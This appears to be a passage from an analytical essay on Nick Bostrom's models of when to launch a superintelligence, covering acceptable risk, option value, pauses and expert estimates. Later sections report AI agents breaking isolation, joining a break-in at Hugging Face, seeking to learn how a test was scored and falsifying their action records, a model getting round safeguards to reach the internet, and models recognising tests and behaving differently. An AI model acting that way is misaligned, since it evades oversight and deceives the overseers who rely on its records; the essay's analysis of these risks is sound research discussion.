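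Most governments care less about later generations than about people alive today, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to them. One critic proposed imagining that everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived out their lives happily. Hardly any politician would be indifferent to that, even though it wouldn't shorten the life of anyone now living.

The model also leaves out things that living people want. Häggström complains that it measures their well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. Other readers objected that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them.

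Bostrom expects concern for relatives to have little net effect on when people want a launch, since an old man may want a later one for his grandchildren and a young woman may want an earlier one for her grandparents. On understanding the world, he replied to readers that AI could explain it better and that most people already live among machines they don't understand. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

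That last reply is the weakest. A woman who hopes that her language, her church or humanity itself will outlive her exists now, and her hope is one of her interests. A person-affecting view that takes people's preferences seriously should count that hope, even if it gives no weight to unborn people for their own sake. How much it counts depends on how much such hopes matter to people compared with their own survival. One of Bostrom's defenders noted that birth rates are falling and that most people do little for their distant descendants. This suggests that many people would give up some of posterity's chances for a long life of their own, but not that they would give up nearly all of them.

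The formula also assumes that q1 is positive, meaning that life is worth living if humanity survives the launch. Some readers worried about near misses, in which an AI or the few people who control it keep everyone else alive in misery. Over 1,400 years, such outcomes would matter even if they were improbable. If each of those years were as bad as an ordinary year is now good, a 1% chance of such an outcome would cancel out 14 good years, more than a third of the years the average person has left.

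### Whether 97% is an acceptable risk

The 97% figure is easy to quote without its assumptions, and Häggström says the prospect of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. One reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. The model treats the two as equivalent, since x, as Bostrom says in a footnote, can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. Most people would call the plan monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about posterity, because the plan leaves survivors who could rebuild.

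Bostrom answered that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to say the model makes such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with vastly unequal lives. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance has some force, since many people judge an intended death more harshly than a risk, but it has less for a laboratory that knows the risk and launches anyway.

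Bostrom's more elaborate models lower the limit. He observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, which suggests that the thousandth extra year is worth less to them than the tenth. People may also care less about distant years. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, and the limit under Bostrom's formula for discounted life is about 44%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is consistent with this, finding that when nobody can make the AI any safer, it is best to launch at a risk of 20% and never to launch at 50%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching is still best at 50%, but not at 80%.

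The paper says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. But its abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so readers have some reason to take it as advice. The defensible conclusion is only that a launch risk of tens of per cent could be worth taking if a superintelligence could cure ageing, if the alternative were never to build one, and if only the length and quality of present lives mattered.

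### Counting people who may exist later

On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may exist later also count. Bostrom originally planned to include this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but, according to the paper's opening note, left it for later work that "might never get done". He had already discussed part of the subject 23 years earlier.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives, even if all the settlers were biological humans. Extinction would lose the entire possible future, whereas a few decades of delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point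 is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should therefore put safety first.

In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that people who count only those now alive should care about speed as well as safety, because present people must survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. His 2026 argument develops one side of a conflict he had already described in the earlier paper.

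Häggström shows how much the choice of view can matter even when only people on Earth are counted. If a new AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, releasing it kills an average of 8,000 people now alive. If one also counts the 10 quadrillion people who Bostrom estimates might live on Earth in the future, the average loss is 10 billion lives. For the war that would kill 1% of people, counting those future people lowers the highest acceptable launch risk from about 0.5% to about one in 250 million, if humanity would fully recover from the war.

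Häggström is wary of such figures because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives can justify almost anything. He would not condemn a one-in-a-million risk on the basis of such a calculation alone. He also thinks arguments about the distant future are unnecessary if AI threatens to kill everyone alive today.

When the only alternative is never to launch, the impersonal view is not always the more cautious one. If humanity without superintelligence would probably destroy itself or could never leave Earth, refusing to launch could also lose most of the future. Jones found something similar when he gave more weight to future generations. As that weight increases, the acceptable risk falls towards zero for an AI that makes people infinitely rich but does not prolong their lives, but it rises above 90% for one that also halves the death rate, because every later generation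 would live longer too. In his simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year. If they live twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time, so a planner who counted them all equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction for this.

The impersonal view is therefore a strong reason against a risky launch now if people could launch a safer AI later, but a much weaker reason for never launching one. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks. For example, an ageing head of state or company founder might gain from a gamble that humanity should refuse.

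Both views give people a reason to make any launch safer, even if they are willing to accept its risks. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of the far future, since doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. But they also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, and in most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger pays off even if future generations count for nothing.

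### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. One reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the actual danger that low, and suggested it was at least 30%.

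Aaronson would accept risk to gain knowledge, not to escape an emergency. He wondered whether AI could help with the climate, war and other crises, but said only that he wanted to see what happened when people tried it.

Other people who use the 2% figure need to say what benefit would come with that risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two members of his family. Any sane passenger would refuse, although a heart patient would gladly accept a 1% risk from surgery.

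Häggström also points out that the danger recurs. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, the same reasoning seems to allow 2% for its successor and for each new model from a rival company. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over n such releases is 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th release, even though each release stayed within the 2% limit. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%.

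The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they might not be. If one safety method protects every model and either works or doesn't, several harmless releases are evidence that it works, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But the models become more capable, so a method that controlled the tenth model might fail on the twentieth.

Repeated risky launches would also lower Bostrom's much higher limit. In his model, people who survive the launch then face a death rate of only 0.07% a year. If each later year instead brought another release with a 2% risk of extinction, life expectancy after the first success would be about 48 years rather than 1,400, and the highest launch risk worth taking for the first AI would fall from 97% to about 16%. To justify a higher risk, the first successful launch would also have to make later ones safe or prevent them.

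## What waiting is worth when a launch cannot be undone

The 97% limit on the launch risk comes from comparing launching today with never launching. But a laboratory with a dangerous AI can usually work on it for another year and then decide whether to launch. So Premise 4 also requires launching now to be better than launching later.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. If the developers wait, they can still build next year, but once they build, nobody can restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should approve an irreversible project only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs by some extra amount. That amount is the option value, the value of keeping a choice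 open until more is known. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose that a successful launch is worth 100, that a failed one costs 300, and that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. Launching now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

That is better than never launching. But suppose the laboratory could first test the system for a year, and people would lose benefits worth 5 because of the delay. With a perfect test, the laboratory would launch only safe systems, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75. If the test missed half of the unsafe systems, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 − 5 = 45. If the test provided no information, the laboratory would still launch after the year, and waiting would be worth 20 − 5 = 15.

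Even a poor test can be worth the delay. In this example, it has to catch only one in twelve of the unsafe systems to make up for the 5 lost by waiting. False alarms reduce the benefit. If the test caught half of the unsafe systems but also led the laboratory to scrap a third of the safe ones, waiting would be worth about 18, slightly less than launching at once.

The laboratory must also be able to act on what it learns. Even a perfect test is useless if its directors will launch whatever the result, or if a rival will launch an equally dangerous system in the meantime. The loss from waiting may also be much greater than 5. If it were above 60, launching now would be better than waiting for a perfect test. A month's delay could cause that much loss during an outbreak that doubles every two days, but seems unlikely to for climate change.

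Waiting to launch an AI can also be irreversible, because some people it might have saved may die during the delay. In Arrow and Fisher's example, by contrast, the valley is still there after a year of waiting.

### How long to wait

Bostrom weighs these two kinds of loss in a timing model. Everyone faces a yearly death rate of m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. The launch risk p falls at a steady proportional rate r as researchers make the AI safer. Waiting a little longer makes the launch more likely to succeed, by r × p per year. But people also die at the rate m0 while they wait, and each of them loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The year they live through while waiting is worth something in itself, which reduces the loss by m1. It is best to launch when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

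r × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1.

Solving for p gives the launch risk at the best moment:

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

Bostrom's usual figures are 1/40 for m0 and 1/1400 for m1. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. When the risk is 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of success by about five percentage points, while the loss from delay is equivalent to only about one. When the risk is 10%, the gain is about one point and the loss is about two, so the best time to launch has already passed.

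If researchers can't make the AI any safer, r is zero and the formula gives 97%, the same limit as the go/no-go model. The possibility of safety progress lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 19%, under the same assumptions about ageing and the value of life. Anyone who cites 97% in favour of launching today is assuming that more safety work would achieve nothing.

The best waiting times in Bostrom's basic model are as follows.

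| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the AI is soon safe enough that waiting longer gains little. If it falls by 1% a year, most people now alive would die before the AI became much safer, so they might as well accept the risk early. The longest waits come at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year.

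Launching early is much more dangerous when safety progress has been slow than when it has been fast. If the risk of launching falls by 90% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk is about 1%, but if it falls by only 1% a year, the best time is when the risk is still 69%. The 69% figure is at least as strong a reason to look for ways to speed up safety research as it is to launch.

When Bostrom varies the assumptions, most of the waits stay within about a decade. For a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If each additional year of life also adds less value than the last, the wait rises to 8.4 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to about 21%.

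The desperate-measure argument depends most on the assumption that the AI would end ageing. If the AI instead raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best time to launch under the same formula would be after about 19 years, when the risk is 6.4%. If it prevented only a tenth of all deaths, or about six million a year, the best time would be after 31 years, when the risk is 1.9%. People who want a superintelligence to end wars or protect the climate therefore have reason to wait much longer than people who want it to cure old age.

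A fast emergency has the opposite effect. Suppose a plague raised everyone's chance of dying to 30% a year for as long as the AI stayed off, and the AI could restore today's death rate but not slow ageing. Launching would then be best at any risk below about 68%, even if safety were improving by 10% a year. This is close to the case defenders of desperate measures have in mind, but it assumes the plague has no other remedy.

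### Extinction instead of individual deaths

Binder's model of deployment risk, published five years before Bostrom's, has the same structure but counts only the survival of humanity. While nobody launches the AI, humanity faces a small yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. A successful launch ends that risk. If the yearly risk is b, it is best to launch when

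p = b / (b + r).

Binder sets b at 0.1% a year and assumes that the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the best time to launch is when the risk is just under 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, humanity would wait about 38 years, four times as long as in Bostrom's model. The waits differ even if both models use the same assumptions about how dangerous the AI is and how fast it is getting safer, because everyday deaths matter greatly to people now alive but hardly affect humanity's chance of surviving.

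In Binder's model, no one should wait forever to launch, however dangerous the AI is. If the yearly risk of extinction never falls below some fixed level, extinction eventually becomes certain, and launching an AI with any chance of success is better than that. This conclusion holds only if a superintelligence is the only way to reduce the background risk, which is premise 3.

The formula also explains why a government may launch too soon for everyone else. If the government puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, it does best to launch once the launch risk falls to about 9%. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts that risk from 12% to 5%. Humanity should keep waiting, but the government will launch, so the technique exposes everyone to a 5% risk that they could have avoided for now. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect. The effect doesn't mean that safety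 research is harmful, because the same technique makes a reckless launch less deadly if one was coming anyway.

### A short pause after the system exists

The discussion so far has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks bursts of progress are more plausible. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have one, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress would then probably slow after they had found the easiest improvements.

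In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. The launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two periods last 1.3 years in total and cut the risk by nearly half, for example from 20% to about 10%. The next five years cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. So it is best to launch after 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, after three and a half months if it starts at 5%, and at once if it starts at 1%. Waiting through the next five years as well, 6.3 years in all, is worthwhile only if the risk starts at 80% or more.

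Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. The speed matters as much as the pause. In another scenario, the system is five years away and the launch risk, now 20%, would fall by 10% a year in the meantime. If developers could choose when to build the system, they would do best to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. A government could easily follow the advice to build quickly but launch without pausing.

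The argument for haste also assumes that a finished system is harmless until someone launches it. In the model, researchers can study even a very dangerous AI without any risk that it escapes, sabotages their work or is stolen. If keeping the system carried even a modest risk, there would be less reason to hurry to build it, but also less reason to keep it for long before launching, so the pause could end up longer or shorter.

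Changes in the death rate around the time of the launch could also alter the best date. Bostrom thinks that AI systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it quickly, because they could help people make biological weapons, while new medicines need trials. Doubling the death rate slightly shortens most of the pauses in his model. Good anti-ageing treatments would lengthen them. If people knew that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a launch with less risk of dying first than they now face over ten years. That makes a strong case for using limited AI tools in medicine, because success there would greatly reduce people's risk of dying while they wait for superintelligence.

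### Deciding by test results

A fixed launch date makes sense only if developers know how dangerous the system is, and in Bostrom's last model they do not. When the system first exists, its true launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time.

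By the time of the first test, the average of the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass makes the safer possibilities more likely and lowers the average to about 24%, while a fail raises it to about 64%. The developers compare launching with waiting, and keep waiting until the results are good enough or more waiting would do more harm than good. This is like the earlier example with the perfect and imperfect tests, but with many weak tests instead of a single strong one.

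Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In the scenario where the system already exists and later progress is 5% a year, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Developers do better in both cases because they can launch early when a system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing.

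The gains from testing are small, at most 3.6% of expected benefit in the eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom made the tests infrequent and insensitive. But the model may also overstate the value of testing, because it leaves out misaligned AIs that could recognise a test and deliberately pass it. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision. A company that has already announced a release date may find that difficult.

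### How a pause can go wrong

In a model, a pause starts and ends when it should, but a real pause might not. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't assign them probabilities, so the list can't show that pausing is a mistake, but several of these harms would remove the whole benefit of waiting.

During a pause, work might continue in secret laboratories, at less careful companies or in countries that refuse to cooperate. An exemption for national security would push it towards the military, which has more interest in weapons and less public oversight. Countries could cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict when one accused another of cheating. Campaigning for a pause might even persuade governments that AI is strategically valuable and make them hurry. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance"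 of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk later responded favourably to a proposal from Amodei to slow down, but a favourable response does not commit him to delaying anything.

Supporters of a slowdown mostly answer that companies and governments should coordinate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States seek agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Bostrom also sees room for a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were level, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle. Such a deal would be hard to reach but considerably easier to check than a ban on all AI research.

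Another danger is that computer chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause. When the pause ended, developers could make a sudden leap to far stronger systems, and society would have missed the chance to get used to the weaker ones. This is a stronger argument against a complete stop on training than against slower progress. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, Ball, as saying that most signatories he knew had a temporary slowdown in mind, and that progress would still be much faster than it is today.

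A temporary pause may also become permanent. Bostrom compares the decision to launch to that of a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. If healthy, middle-aged people always control the launch, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, while the old and sick keep dying. A fixed expiry date would help, as would agreeing in advance which test results would end the pause.

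The remaining items are mainly political. A pause that came too early would look pointless and make people reluctant to try again. If people ignored a warning and no disaster followed, those who gave it would lose credibility, even if they had been right about the risk. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Enforcement might require powerful surveillance, and a recession could make people more hostile to one another. Campaigners might turn to violence, or AI companies might band together defensively and sideline their own safety researchers. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to whatever dangers a better AI could have reduced.

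Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that many of these objections apply to any attempt to regulate a profitable technology, and that most of the damage would be easier to repair than a failed launch, since legislators can amend a bad rule. A surveillance system that nobody can dismantle is a more serious worry because it would also be irreversible. Bostrom grants that calls for a pause might do some good even if they failed, for instance by attracting money for safety research.

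Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up part of its lead on extra precautions. It needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it is short when the race is close, and Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months at most. Governments could make a pause last longer, but their involvement would also make several of the other failures more likely.

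### The choice in late 2026

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources say that these models are far more powerful than anything on sale and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. The models are not yet superintelligent, because they have not surpassed humans in virtually every field. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

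Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for the companies' own use. That would leave the companies free to release them later, and customers might still get some of the benefits through limited products. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because a company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal one got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

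These incidents are evidence that a finished system can act before its makers launch it. They also make the definition of a launch harder to apply. A company that never releases a model but lets it write code, run experiments and manage computers has still put it to work in the world with a good deal of freedom. If the model helps to train its successor, a hidden flaw could pass into the next system before anyone outside the company has used the first one.

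Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argued that developers can change the odds by how they train, test and restrain their systems, so AI is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. The same assumption separates Bostrom's timing model from his simpler one, and it is a reason to delay a launch, provided that developers use the time well.

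Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei says it may lengthen. The article attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. It also reports a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so even a short wait could slow that improvement noticeably.

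The proposed wait applies to using a model in research, not releasing it to the public, but Bostrom's figures give a rough idea of its possible value. He assumes that safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year in the first few months after a system exists. At that rate, 14 days of work would remove about 4.5% of the initial risk, 60 days 18%, and 90 days 26%. If a 90-day wait delayed a cure for ageing by the same amount, about 15 million people would die in the meantime. Even so, in his basic model, the wait would raise average life expectancy if the launch risk was above about 2.3%. The calculation supports Amodei's recommendation better than it supports his company's practice, though it assumes that researchers would make such rapid progress in those three months.

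Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is real progress, but these fixes do not show that the next model will share its makers' aims. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, and without that willingness, much of the option value would disappear. Anthropic would lose money and part of its lead by waiting longer, while its competitors remain free to carry on.

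## Why the odds are likely to be misjudged

Bostrom, Binder and Jones could assume a launch risk and work out what followed from it. A laboratory deciding whether to launch a finished system during a pandemic would have to estimate that risk, perhaps within days, and could get it badly wrong even if everyone there was careful and honest.

### How far experts disagree

Prominent researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 0% to 99.9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, 46% from Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun's estimate is 0%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In Bostrom's timing model, differences that large can change the best choice from launching at once to waiting more than a decade.

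Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because many of the researchers give no time frame and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, appears at 10–20% in the first list and about 50% in the second.

Surveys that ask everyone the same question avoid part of the problem. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. That gap alone could reverse a decision to launch. If an AI had an even chance of stopping a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity, launching it would reduce expected deaths only if the risk from launching it were below 5.3%, a threshold that falls between the median and the mean.

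More recent figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, where a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%.

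The two groups may disagree less than these numbers suggest. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen by then, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031.

These figures describe the risk from AI in general, including futures in which companies test their systems for years or governments intervene, rather than the risk of an emergency launch. The institute's forecasters, optimists and pessimists alike, thought that faster progress raises the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt, and an emergency launch would leave almost none. A laboratory that borrowed the experts' 5% or 10% would therefore probably start with too low an estimate. It would also have difficulty deciding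 which experts to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Low estimates from these experts may be uninformed, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to study its dangers.

### What tests can settle

Häggström argues that even tests, which should be better evidence than opinion, cannot cover every situation a system will meet after its release, however many are run. He adds that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in advanced models for months after release.

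The odds are hard to judge partly because tests can miss rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, one action in a thousand might still be harmful. An AI that ran a country's factories could take a million actions a day, which at that rate could mean as many as a thousand harmful actions a day. This limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what the AI will face. In an emergency they probably aren't, because much of the situation is new.

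The AI may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than the same company's older ones.

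These scores depend partly on the sample. Every model rated transcripts from Anthropic's Claude the most like real use, so Li and colleagues had to correct for the source of the transcripts. They also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices unprompted and behaves better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, treats these as separate questions and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

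Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. A press release on the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), reports that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models not to scheme against their users. The models' covert behaviour decreased, but they became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from noticing the test. Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is, since it might misbehave in a simulation because nothing real is at stake.

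Suppose that one system in five is unsafe, that safe systems always pass a test, and that unsafe ones fail half the time when they don't recognise it. If unsafe systems never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 11%. If they recognise it nine times in ten and then behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%. The test then catches one unsafe system in twenty, which is too few to justify the year's delay in the earlier example, where it had to catch one in twelve. But this is hardly a reason to launch, because a laboratory with tests this weak also has reason to doubt its estimate that four systems in five are safe.

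### The incidents of 2026

Testing a system requires running it, so testing is itself a limited launch, as Häggström points out. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that an oversight had made impossible to complete honestly.

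Together, the agents did things that none could have done alone, so testing each agent separately would have underestimated them. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and investigators rely on such records to judge whether a system is safe. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, both of which OpenAI had described at a security conference. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR did not see them beforehand.

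The agents were trying to pass a test, and the incident provides little evidence about the probability that an AI will kill everyone. But it does show that a leading developer misjudged what its agents would do in its own experiment. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish what causes such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A laboratory facing a fast-moving plague might have to deploy its AI before it had those answers.

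### Choosing between losses

People also interpret risks differently when every option looks bad. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family at the time, and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, more than the certain loss, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

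Two years later, Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in choices about lives. They asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme meant that 400 would certainly die, 78% preferred the second, a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When other participants read that the first programme would save 200 people, which is the same result, only 28% chose the gamble.

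How people describe an emergency can therefore affect how much risk they will take. In his remark about the climate, Schmidt judges every policy against a goal he considers out of reach, so even a useful cut in emissions looks like a loss. The same cut is a gain worth protecting when compared with the warming that current policies would bring.

But people facing losses sometimes accept a certain loss rather than gamble. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between losing 5 pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83% accepted the certain loss, as people do when they buy insurance. A launch that its makers believe to be very safe resembles this choice, and they might be too cautious about it. The participants were also making quick, imaginary choices, while a board or a cabinet would argue over a real one. The experiments offer an analogy for a launch decision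 and a reason to describe the options in more than one way before making it.

### Leaders with little left to lose

A leader may also take a bad bet deliberately. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analyse how citizens can control a head of state who knows far more than they do about a foreign war. Since citizens can't tell whether the decision to fight was wise, they have to judge the leader by the result. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to go on fighting.

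Suppose a country would lose 100 by making peace now, and its president would lose office. If it fights on, it has a 10% chance of winning with no further losses and a 90% chance of being defeated and losing 150. The country would lose 135 on average by fighting on, so it should stop. But the president can stay in office only if the country fights on and wins. In a study of civil wars, Prorok (2013) argues that this incentive to keep fighting is greatest for leaders whom others hold responsible for the war.

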